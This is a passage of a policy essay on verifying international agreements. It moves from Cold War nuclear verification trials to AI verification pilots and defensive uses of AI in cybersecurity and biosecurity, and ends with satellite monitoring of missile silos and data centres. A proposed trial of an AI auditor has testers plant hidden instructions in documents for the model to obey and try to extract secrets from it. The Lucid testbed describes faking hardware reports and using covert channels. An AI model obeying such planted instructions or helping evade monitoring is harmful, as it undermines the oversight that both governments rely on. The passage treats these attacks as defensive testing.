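The treaty took effect three years after the two governments decided to hold the experiment. The timing model's average for two governments happens to be 36 months too, but these governments had signed their treaty long before and were checking explosions, which are much simpler than factory records. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so American teams never used CORRTEX on a Soviet test under the treaty it had helped to rescue.

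### A system that nobody adopted

The Trilateral Initiative had a different outcome. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began it in September 1996 to find a way for the agency to monitor plutonium and uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. Some of it was still shaped into bomb parts, which the inspectors could not be allowed to see.

Engineers designed a detector that measured a sealed container and showed only whether it held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. They built prototypes and demonstrated the approach, and lawyers drafted a model agreement for using it. In September 2002 the three parties declared their work complete, but neither country then put any material under the system.

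The equipment still needed work, but politics was the larger obstacle. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had supported the initiative, but their successors had other priorities. The governments had not settled how much material they would submit or who would pay for the inspections. A Russian storage plant, an obvious candidate for monitoring, did not open until 2003. Above all, no pending treaty required the system, so a government that did nothing in 2002 broke no promise and lost nothing it valued. The 1988 experiment, by contrast, dealt with one objection to a treaty that both countries' leaders at the time said they wanted.

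### What Britain and Norway could test

Trials can also include a country with no nuclear weapons. In 2007 Britain and Norway began working out how such a country could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping Norway build a bomb, so a leak of warhead design information would have broken it.

In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegian officials played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a weapon and British officials played the inspectors, reversing the two countries' real positions. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the nuclear material. The inspectors practised sealing containers, following them between rooms and negotiating for access to places the hosts wanted to keep closed. In 2010 Norwegian inspectors visited a British site to practise the same kind of negotiation. The two countries also built a radiation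 detector that would hide the detailed measurements.

Norwegian participation was a good test of whether people who are not allowed to know how a warhead works can still inspect one. It also let British experts see an inspection from the other side. But the two countries are allies and neither had any reason to cheat, and such an exercise reveals badly written procedures much more easily than deliberate tricks.

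### Four things to learn from a trial

These cases tested different things, and good evidence of one may be no evidence of another.

| Question | A useful test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the device work? | Compare its readings with an answer known in advance | Real cheats may differ from test cases |
| Does it leak secrets? | The host's experts try to get secrets out of it | A better attacker may succeed later |
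| Can officials operate it together? | Rehearse everything, including customs, escorts and disputes | The procedures may break down in a crisis |
| Is the other side willing? | Ask it to accept something costly | Its leaders may change |

The 1988 experiment provided good evidence on the first and third. Its evidence on secrecy was weaker, since a country that learns a secret from a device has no reason to reveal that it did. Britain and Norway mostly tested how officials work together. The Trilateral Initiative made progress on the engineering, and its outcome was the clearest evidence about willingness.

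A trial reveals more about a rival's willingness to reach an agreement when it demands more of the rival. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival sincerely wants an agreement. A sincere rival would agree to a demanding trial 90% of the time, and an insincere one 30% of the time. If the rival agrees, the chance that it is sincere rises to 75%. If the trial is so easy that an insincere rival would agree 80% of the time, and a sincere one still 90%, the chance rises only to 53%. Letting a rival's engineers work beside a nuclear device is therefore much better evidence of sincerity than sending a delegation to a conference.

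### Whether trials create trust or follow it

Participants in the 1988 experiment remember it as building trust. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, as saying that the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists mattered more than any monitoring procedure. Evgeny Avrorin, another Soviet participant, thought the experiments were the key to all the later cooperation between the two countries' laboratories. These memories come from people whose project succeeded, and people who worked on the Trilateral Initiative might give less hopeful accounts.

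Political will came before the official experiment. Gorbachev had been in power for three years, both governments had ordered the work, and the James Martin Center calls the experiment a product of the Cold War thaw. Trust among scientists may also have had little effect on the presidents.

Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed seismologists who had worked on the joint projects and found that the seismologists already knew most of the results, including the difference in the rock. Amramina and Pilipenko think the projects mattered because they demonstrated the facts to politicians and the public, which left officials much less room to misuse the uncertainty.

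But that only helped bring into force a treaty the governments already wanted. The scientists' stations had also weakened the technical case against a ban on all tests, by detecting explosions far smaller than an ordinary nuclear test. No such ban followed, because the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing, as it said on the day of the Nevada experiment. The most likely explanation is that a trial can remove a sincere objection, or make an insincere one embarrassing, but a government that doesn't want the agreement can find another objection.

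It is unclear which kind of objection blocks agreements on AI. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that there is no clear consensus on how much a well-tested verification system would change governments' decisions.

### Research that rivals can share

American and Chinese researchers are already studying the subject together. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, published the paper by Shih and colleagues, who include researchers from both countries. They start with lessons from earlier cooperation, then look at how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check. For instance, "we develop AI safely" is too vague to check, but "this data centre trained no new models in March" may be specific enough.

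The paper treats its three approaches to checking such claims as complementary. Oversight relies largely on people and institutions, such as inspectors and auditors. Proofs rely on mathematical or cryptographic evidence, and infrastructure relies on equipment in and around the data centre. The paper also considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. It is a basis for discussion rather than a trial, since it still calls for public authorities and companies to help work out arrangements that both countries could accept.

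Joint research has its own dangers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four: joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or let a rival plant something harmful. They assess four areas of research for these dangers and judge verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and model evaluations.

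Evaluations are risky because measuring the limits of a model's abilities often involves finding ways to extend them. A rival could use shared computing equipment for weapons research as easily as for safety research. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. One example is a common definition of an AI incident. It would be useful for the alert system that *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes Washington and Beijing discussing in September. The two governments could practise using such a system with invented incidents and reveal almost nothing.

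Bucknall and colleagues say verification research seems safer because it can be limited to claims that one side has already made. They compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft first. The main danger is that a country could plant a hidden flaw that lets it pretend to comply. They suggest developing the system in public and paying outsiders who find faults.

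An AI auditor would be less reassuring than a network tap because, in following up leads, it may discover things neither side had declared. It is therefore safer to trial it first with invented records than with real ones.

American and Chinese researchers have kept talking even when relations between their countries were poor. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 student essay, counts twelve rounds of dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019, which produced a shared glossary of AI terms. The essay also acknowledges that this research rarely reaches policymakers in Washington. The seismologists of 1986 had an advantage in reaching policymakers because their Soviet partner was a vice-president of the Academy and their project served Gorbachev's policy.

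Testable evidence has some public support in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on the website of Tsinghua University's security centre, Dong recommends tamper-evident records of what AI systems do and third-party tests that others can repeat.

### The pilots of 2026

Two companies are building equipment that could be used in such trials. Both describe their own products and would gain if governments spent more on verification. One is Amodo, a British engineering company run by Tom Milton, who acknowledges in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that he is promoting its business. He estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on verification, and that total spending so far is below £15 million.

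Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, described in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot combines network taps with repeated computation on a trusted machine. Comparing the results is hard because running the same model twice often gives slightly different outputs. Amodo uses a method from *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) that checks each piece of a model's output against the prediction of a trusted copy. A substituted or altered model should produce larger mismatches than harmless rounding differences do.

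Amodo has also built a prototype that limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training a large model usually requires much more of this traffic than answering users' questions. The research institute MIRI ran its own experiments and found that such limits distinguish the two activities (*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*). This is useful support from outside the company, although MIRI also has a stake in the technology because it favours strict international limits on AI.

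The American start-up Lucid Computing has published the more detailed test plan in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The company is fitting its equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each at a government-funded research institute, where the servers will continue to do ordinary work. The equipment has to support claims about where the chips are, what they are being used for, and which model they have loaded.

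The institute controls the attacks, and Lucid won't see the plan beforehand. The institute's testers will try to fake the chips' reports and power readings, send data out through hidden channels and tamper with the hardware. Lucid has set some targets in advance. For example, the system's estimate of computing work from power use should be within 10% of known benchmarks, and the system should detect if someone moves the chips. Before testing begins, the two sides will agree on rules for publishing the results, including failures.

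Lucid has given itself 18 months and has not published any results from these attacks. It says that 16 chips are far fewer than a leading AI data centre uses, that the system can't detect undeclared chips, and that none of this is good enough for a treaty. Even a perfect result would leave the hardest part of a trial between rivals untested, because all the testers come from one side.

Koopmanschap and Barten likewise leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and warn that problems of law and sovereignty may stop an agreement before technical limits do. Even within one country, developers can be reluctant to cooperate. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that, earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models.

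### A trial for an AI auditor

The pilots test equipment for inspecting AI, but nobody has yet held a comparable trial of AI as the inspector. Such a trial could be modelled on Lucid's plan and the 1988 experiment. The nuclear scientists could judge each method because they had independent measurements of the same explosion. To judge an AI auditor, the organisers also need to know the right answer, which they can ensure by inventing the records and hiding violations in some of them.

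Suppose the United States and China want to test the auditor that reads missile factory records.

1. They agree on the exact model, the questions it will answer and the error rates they will accept. Nobody may change the model after this point.
2. Each country's team invents the records of 350 factories and hides a violation in 50 of them. Each team deposits a cryptographic commitment to its answers, so it can't alter them later.
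3. The auditor reads all 700 sets in a sealed facility, without any sign of which country wrote them.
4. Both teams attack the system. They forge documents, hide instructions in them for the model to obey, and try to recover made-up secrets from its reports, its power use and its memory after deletion.
5. A third party that both accept compares the results with the answers and publishes them, including every failure. Singapore might be suitable, since it has already hosted a conference that produced research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries.

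In the earlier example, most of an auditor's accusations could be trusted only if it accused no more than 0.5% of honest states. If the auditor makes no false accusations in 600 honest cases, the governments can be about 95% confident that its false accusation rate is below 0.5% for cases of that kind. This test is strict, since an auditor with a true rate of 0.1% would still fail it 45% of the time. The governments might therefore use more cases and allow a few errors.

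One hundred test violations, half from each country, are enough to test detection. If the governments require the auditor to catch at least 90 of them, an auditor with a true detection rate of 80% has less than a 1% chance of passing, while one with a rate of 95% passes about 99% of the time. The governments should also report the results for each country separately, in case the auditor is much better at catching one side's violations than the other's.

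No calculation like this works for leaks or deliberate attacks. A thousand failed attempts are weak evidence that the next one will fail, because the next attacker may have a better idea, and either team may hold back its best method to use on real secrets later. Outside testers who are paid a large reward for every flaw they find would reduce this problem, and so would a team from a third country. Publishing a flaw can also help cheats, so the organisers might describe the type of failure at once and release the details after engineers have fixed it.

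Invented records are also tidier than real ones, so after a successful first round, the two countries could move on to old files from closed factories. They could then run the auditor alongside human inspectors, who would still make every decision. Before any of this, China would have to decide which ministry would represent it.

Such a trial saves the most time if governments run it while the technology is still improving. Suppose a year-long trial would do 12 of the 24 months of work that each government needs on average. If the governments finish the trial before the capability date, the average time until both are ready falls from 36 months to 18, but if they start it on that date, the average falls only to 30.

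A government can begin trials without a partner. Milton points out that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites between 1988 and 1990 to find out whether it could prove its compliance without revealing secrets. An American or Chinese agency could similarly test an AI auditor on its own old files and have its own spies try to steal them.

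## Defensive uses of AI that need no agreement with a rival

A government can test an AI auditor on its own files, but the auditor can't help anyone keep an agreement until a rival takes part. Other uses of AI are *one-sided defences*, measures that lower harm even if no rival adopts them. For example, a hospital in Ohio that fixes its software is immediately safer, whether or not any hospital in China does the same.

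### What one country can do alone

Finding and fixing software flaws is the most developed kind of one-sided defence. An AI system reads a program's code, looks for mistakes, tries to exploit each one to confirm it is real, then writes a patch and tests it. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems did this without human help. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs and patched 43 of them, taking about 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 a task.

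Fifteen months later the scale was much larger. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and generated patches for them. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a machine gain much more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,300 a flaw. People still have to review the patches. If Linux's maintainers spent two hours on each, the review would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work.

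AI can also watch a network for intruders. Suppose a large company logs a million events a day, and an intruder causes ten of them. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, too many for a small security team. A model that investigates every alarm and passes the 20 most suspicious to the team could make the filter usable. This should work well against attacks like the AI-run ones of autumn 2026, which were noisy, and less well against a patient government attacker.

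Companies that make DNA to order can help defend against biological weapons by comparing each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who is buying. AI has made this harder, because protein-design software can produce variants of dangerous proteins that screening software doesn't detect. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software missed many such variants, but detected about 97% of the most worrying ones after its makers updated it. A country can require its own suppliers to screen orders, but a buyer can still try a foreign supplier.

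Watching for outbreaks limits the damage from an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. AI can look for odd patterns in hospital records or unfamiliar genetic material in sewage. If cases double every five days, spotting an outbreak 15 days sooner means responding when there are an eighth as many cases. The US government pays for some of this work through the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research. Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly review, reports that the government committed more than $5 billion to the programme in July. Detecting and tracing biological threats is only one of the programme's many aims.

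A government can also use AI to prepare its negotiating position. A model could compare a draft agreement with earlier treaties, play the other side in rehearsals, and work out which concessions the defence ministry would refuse. This doesn't require any other country's consent, and it might stop the government from signing terms it can't carry out. But most of the benefit comes only if the rival later agrees to something, so it is a weaker example of one-sided defence than the others.

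### Early access for defenders

Defenders gain most if they get a new capability before attackers do. The best-known attempt to do this is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, more than 99% of them still unpatched. Some recipients fixed flaws quickly. In a single release that April, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found.

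The US government launched its own scheme, GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July 2026. The Treasury and the departments of Homeland Security and Defense set it up under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. GOLD EAGLE is a clearinghouse that applies frontier AI models to reports of software flaws and sends the most urgent warnings and fixes to defenders in government and industry. Six weeks is fast for a government, although Mintz noted in August that the terms were still unsettled. The scheme's value depends on how much sooner recipients of its warnings fix their software.

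Anyone who gives early warning has to decide how many organisations to tell, because telling more of them protects more but makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten organisations and 39% with 50. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's plan for handling flaws that AI discovers leaves this choice to the people who maintain the software.

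### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs on about 70% of websites. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that its small team of maintainers had known about one bug for two years. The bug had stumped human developers, but researchers turned it into working exploits in two weeks with AI help, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The security company Calif found a critical flaw using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, and another company, Wiz, independently discovered two. The pair, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in.

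The researchers reported the flaws privately to PHP's security team. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) dates the report of the first flaw to 27 August, the first version of its fix to 25 September and the final version to 18 October. The fix changed 390 files because code throughout PHP relied on the old way of handling memory shortages. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others prepared protections. Everyone was supposed to keep quiet until Thursday 22 October.

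News of the flaws leaked on the Tuesday, when an anonymous post, a screenshot of an attack tool and a short video appeared online, and a security company publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Daubois blames several people who chose not to wait, which makes the leak a good example of the unilateralist's curse. PHP's team brought the release forward by a day and published the fixes on 21 October.

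At least one attacker had started even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October. *Reputation Radar #17* (Reput.io, 2026) adds that Amazon couldn't tell how the information had leaked. OpenAI says that AI found the flaws before attackers did (quoted in *PHP2Shell*, Constantin, 2026), and no known evidence contradicts this, but attackers caught up before defenders had a patch.

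On 21 October, website operators around the world, including government agencies and media organisations, took services offline while they prepared to update. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that these shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had broken in.

Over the next few days attackers made many attempts with little success. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), which uses data from the security company's own customers, counts 1,187 internet addresses that had sent attack requests by 25 October. Half had sent only one request, although the known methods need several. On the Thursday, 405 addresses started sending requests within five hours. Most of these had recently been used in attacks on React2Shell, so someone had probably redirected an existing group of machines to a new target.

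According to CrowdSec, attacks were not succeeding because no public exploit worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. But a researcher did record a successful attack on a decoy server on 24 October. Two days later, nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

The quiet had ended by 28 October, when Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls. By 4 November Ferreira was describing a new exploit that was severely damaging servers. On 23 November a further flaw reopened the same route of attack, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026).

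In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of early victims doesn't tell us whether it had, because the shutdowns and emergency protections may have kept that number low.

### From a patch to a protected server

Defenders also have an adoption lag, which is the time between when a defence first works and when it protects the organisations that need it. Before a patch protects a website, the operator has to hear about the patch, check that it doesn't break the site, install it, and restart every PHP process, since the old code keeps running until then.

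PHP's team took 55 days to get from the first report to a published patch. Twelve hours after publication, operators had patched only 199,000 of about 156 million installations, or 0.13%, according to figures from the security company Qualys cited by Reput.io. That share must have risen since. But *Qualys offers free help after PHP2Shell flaw disclosure* (Sugue, 2026) reports that more than 70% of installations may never receive a patch, because so many sites run versions that PHP's team no longer supports. AI could write patches for the old versions cheaply, but many of those sites may have nobody to install them.

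Filters can shorten the lag, because one company can protect thousands of customers at once. CrowdSec used the leaked details to write a rule that blocks the malicious requests, and had it running 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP published its patch. A filter is only a stopgap, because an attacker may find a form of request that it doesn't recognise. Wrong advice also spreads quickly in an emergency. Daubois points out that most people recommended switching off a setting, but doing so helped with only one of the two flaws.

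Governments can give orders to their own agencies. On 26 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with the flaws, but it can't order private businesses, such as dental practices, to update their websites.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that society should plan around the time defenders need. Her term *adaptation buffer* refers to the period between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its spread to models anyone can get. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Good forecasts lengthen the buffer because preparation can start before the capability exists.

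Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands permanently. The most advanced systems need enormous amounts of computing, so governments have some hope of controlling who builds them. But the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. If the danger is a model that can help a novice attack a power grid, restricting it means watching more and more people each year, and eventually anyone with a good home computer. She does support modest delays, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer.

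She would use the time to help infrastructure companies rework their security, build defensive software with the newest models, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as illustrations, not expert recommendations.

Toner wrote that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Models with public weights have been catching up faster than that, which shortens the buffer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best models by about three months on average, and the best of them are still only months behind. That average covers many tests, and the gap could be wider or narrower for hacking or biology.

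Suppose attackers get a capability *L* months after defenders do and take another *a* months to use it. Defenders who need *d* months to prepare are ready in time if *d* < *L* + *a*. If *L* is three months and *a* is two, roughly the time criminals took to misuse Artex, defenders have five months. A fix like PHP's would take nearly two of those months, leaving about three for everyone to install it. A bank can install a fix in that time, but reworking the security of every water company in a country would take much longer.

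L is three months only if attackers can't use the best models in the meantime. Once a developer sells access to the public, an attacker who gets around the safeguards has the capability as soon as everyone else does, and L falls to zero. Schemes like Glasswing can create a buffer that ordinary commercial release would remove.

The buffer can also end without warning. Toner worries that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking. Artex came close to this, since it turned models that attackers already had into a working break-in tool. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail, and doubts it would work if several new dangers arrived within a few years.

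### The slowest defender

Defence also has a weakest-link problem. Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals and each has an independent 99% chance of installing a patch in time. The chance that all of them do is about 0.004%, so an attacker willing to target any hospital will almost certainly find an unpatched one. If slow adoption defeats agreements, it might defeat defence too.

But the country still gains a great deal, because on average only ten hospitals remain open to attack instead of 1,000. Preventing every breach is a weakest-link task, which fails if even one hospital stays vulnerable. Total damage, though, is mostly the sum of the damage at each hospital, so each patch helps. An agreement between two rivals doesn't offer this partial success, because if one refuses, the other's effort may achieve nothing.

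This reply is weaker where many organisations depend on one supplier. When attackers used Artex to compromise a backup service, its customers would have suffered even if they had installed every patch on their own machines. But securing the service would have protected all of them, so a government with a limited budget should probably start with shared suppliers.

### Tools that also help attackers

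The researchers who made the old PHP bug exploitable in two weeks wanted to fix it, but an attacker with the same model could have done the same work. Attackers also used to be slowed down by having to adapt an exploit to each version of PHP. "With AI this is no longer a barrier," Wiz wrote. An attacker needs only one flaw to break into a Linux machine, so they don't have to pay for all 948.

Defenders also have some advantages. A company can search its own code for flaws before it releases a product, when no attacker has a copy. A good patch protects everyone who installs it from every exploit for the flaw it fixes. Mozilla argues that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders may finally be able to find them all.

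The evidence so far supports somewhat less optimism than that. OpenAI found that stronger models discover more flaws in Linux, so next year's model may find flaws in a program that looks clean this year. The PHP fixes also left open a route that phpAfterShell later exploited, and programmers add new mistakes with new code. Defenders can probably stay ahead on software that is actively maintained and automatically updated. Abandoned software is likely to become much more dangerous, because AI makes it easier to attack and nobody is fixing it.

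### Defences that alarm a rival

A strong defence can look like preparation for an attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because each feared the other might strike first and then use its defences to block the weakened retaliation. A country whose power grid no one could hack might likewise feel freer to hack other countries' grids.

A rival also can't easily tell what a government does with the flaws it finds. The US Defense Department helps run GOLD EAGLE and also conducts cyber operations abroad, so Chinese officials might suspect that it keeps the best flaws for itself. Secret research on pathogens raises the same suspicion, even if its only purpose is to develop vaccines.

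Sharing the benefits reduces this problem. Chinese companies also use PHP and Linux, so a published patch protects their servers as much as American ones. Masks and sewage monitoring can't hurt anyone. Patches may also close off a rival's secret access to American networks. Its intelligence agencies will dislike that, but its government can hardly object in public to another country securing its own networks. It is much harder to reassure a rival about defences that only one side has, such as a secret system for intercepting missiles.

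### Where defence can replace an agreement

Even imperfect defences give governments more time to reach an agreement. In the timing model, delaying all 20 attackers by a year raises the chance that coordination comes before an attack from 0.4% to 18%. If defences also leave only five attackers able to succeed, the chance rises to about 25%. Cutting the number to five without any delay gives only about 5%. An attack still usually comes first, but with good defences it may do far less harm.

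How far defence can stand in for coordination depends on the threat.

| Threat | Can one-sided defence stand in? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals using old software flaws | Mostly | Ordinary security practice stops nearly all such attacks |
| A state attacking a power grid | Partly | Defence raises the cost, but a determined state can keep trying |
| A small group making a biological weapon | Partly | Screening and early detection help, but the group can shop abroad and infection crosses borders |
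| Two militaries misreading each other's AI systems | Only a little | Each can restrain its own systems, but needs to know what the other's are doing |
| A rival secretly breaking an arms limit | No | Defence neither reveals the violation nor removes the weapons |

Defence is the better first investment against criminals, who would never sign an agreement. For biological threats, a country needs both defence and agreements, since it can stockpile vaccines alone but can't inspect a foreign DNA supplier without the cooperation of the supplier's government. In the last two cases, a government most needs information about its rival. Watching the rival from outside may provide some of that information, but patching the government's own servers won't.

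## Independent monitoring from open sources

Researchers, journalists and companies can monitor a state without its consent, using evidence that anyone can buy or look up. They don't need any government to adopt their methods first, so they avoid the wait for unanimous agreement that slows adoption of a shared AI auditor.

### What outsiders can use

Commercial satellites photograph some places almost every day. Builders apply for permits, local officials announce finished buildings, customs offices publish trade figures, engineers write papers, and employees talk to reporters.

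AI helps mainly by sorting this material. Suppose analysts divide China into 960,000 squares of ten square kilometres. At 30 seconds a square, one person would need about 8,000 hours to look at them all. A model that wrongly flags one square in a thousand would produce about 960 false leads, which the same person could check in two weeks at five minutes each.

Finding a secret site is a best-shot good, because one competent monitor can inform everyone. If five groups each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a site, the chance that at least one does is 83%. Under the timing model's assumptions, if each group takes 24 months on average, the first finds the site after about five months, while two governments need 36 months to adopt a shared tool.

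However, independent monitoring benefits the public only if the monitor publishes its findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model of data centres to companies, so only its customers benefit.

### The silos in the Chinese desert

In June 2021 two American analysts, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, revealed that China was building about 120 silos for long-range nuclear missiles near Yumen, in the north-western province of Gansu. Eveleth found the silos while working with Lewis as a fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

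*Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) explains that the main clue came from Jilantai, a training area for China's missile force. Builders there had put distinctive shelters over silo sites, and satellites had photographed silo parts lying outside. Eveleth searched for the same shelters elsewhere.

He needed frequent images of a wide area. The American company Planet supplied them almost daily, at about three metres per pixel. Sharper images existed, but each covered only about 30 square miles, and the silo field spread over 700. Photographing the field once in high resolution would have taken at least 24 images, even for someone who already knew where it was.

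The shelters stood about three kilometres apart. Some images showed a round excavation before a shelter covered it, and trenches connected groups of ten sites to what may have been launch control centres. Lewis and Eveleth first thought the work had started after February 2021, then found traces they had missed in older images from March 2020. The Anchorage Daily News (2021) carried the story on 30 June, 15 months after construction began but only about four months after it sped up.

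According to Kristensen and Korda (2021), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington research group, found a second field near Hami in July, and a research unit at the US Air Force's university found a third near Ordos in August.

China's state-owned *Global Times* reported suggestions that the silos might be wind turbine foundations, according to Arise News. This was a reasonable alternative explanation. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* describes another Chinese site with similar spacing that sharper images showed to be a wind farm.

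FAS also examined a radar image of one Yumen shelter, which showed activity in the middle but little detail. Better evidence came by late 2021, when builders had taken down more than 40 shelters, exposing what looked like silo hatches, with access roads and small buildings arranged as they were at Jilantai. American officials also appeared to confirm the finding, but they had their own reasons to draw attention to a Chinese build-up. The uncovered sites are stronger evidence than the officials' statements because anyone could compare the sites with both explanations. FAS still called the silos "suspected" and warned against confirmation bias.

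Nobody outside the Chinese government could tell how many silos would hold missiles. Lewis thought China was probably building more silos than missiles, so that an attacker wouldn't know which to hit. Eveleth was neutral. In December 2025 the Pentagon said that China had probably loaded more than 100 silos. Korda (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that his team at FAS couldn't find enough evidence in commercial images to corroborate this, and that the Pentagon may have relied on informants or intercepted communications.

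The discovery affected governments' statements more than their actions. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reports that the American secretary of state expressed concern, the head of US Strategic Command called the build-up a "strategic breakout", and Republicans in Congress demanded faster modernisation of American nuclear weapons. The State Department also urged China to discuss ways to reduce the risk of an arms race. China's foreign ministry said it wasn't aware of the situation at Hami. China kept building, and the Pentagon's estimate of China's nuclear warheads rose from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024. According to Korda, the Pentagon still sees no Chinese interest in broader arms control talks.

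China had broken no agreement by digging the silos, so nobody could demand that it stop.

### Counting the fans on a data centre

A large AI data centre is also hard to hide from a satellite. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

The researchers identify the type of cooling equipment, then count the units and their fans. They convert this information into cooling capacity using a statistical model based on hundreds of products. Since nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, the cooling capacity indicates how much power the computers can draw. The researchers divide that power by the amount each chip needs, with an allowance for other equipment, to get the number of chips.

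| Question | Main evidence | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the sites? | News, permits and images | Good for large sites, but Epoch AI's database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval: 30% to 79%) |
| When did a site open? | Dated images | Usually no more exact than the gap between clear images |
| How much power can its computers use? | Cooling equipment | Within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time |
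| How many chips does it hold? | Power and the likely type of chip | Less certain than power, because the type is often inferred |
| Who uses it? | Company statements and leaks | Often unknown |
| Which model is running, and why? | Disclosures and leaks | Images don't answer this |

In Omaha, Nebraska, the method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for one Google building, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook the type of cooling and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

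Less paperwork is usually available for Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and computing capacity equal to 81,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. If the usual error applies, the true power is probably between 120 and 240 megawatts, which corresponds to about 58,000 to 113,000 H100s, assuming no mistake about the chips.

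The researchers concluded that one building had opened by 12 May 2026 because its fans were spinning and cars were parked outside. A crane had still been standing over it in March. For another building, they relied on a local government notice that construction had passed an official check, then added three months for installing servers. They also multiplied its capacity by about 76%, the reported share of the area's server racks in use, which can't be checked from satellite images.

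Even a rough estimate can correct a large misunderstanding. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the Horinger site in China has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre. If that estimate were off by 40% in either direction, Horinger would still be far smaller.

### Small sites and unknown purposes

These methods work best on sites whose owners aren't trying to hide them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a government that is trying to hide a site, and calculate that 5,000 H100 chips need about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than ten megawatts of power, so a state could put the chips inside an ordinary one.

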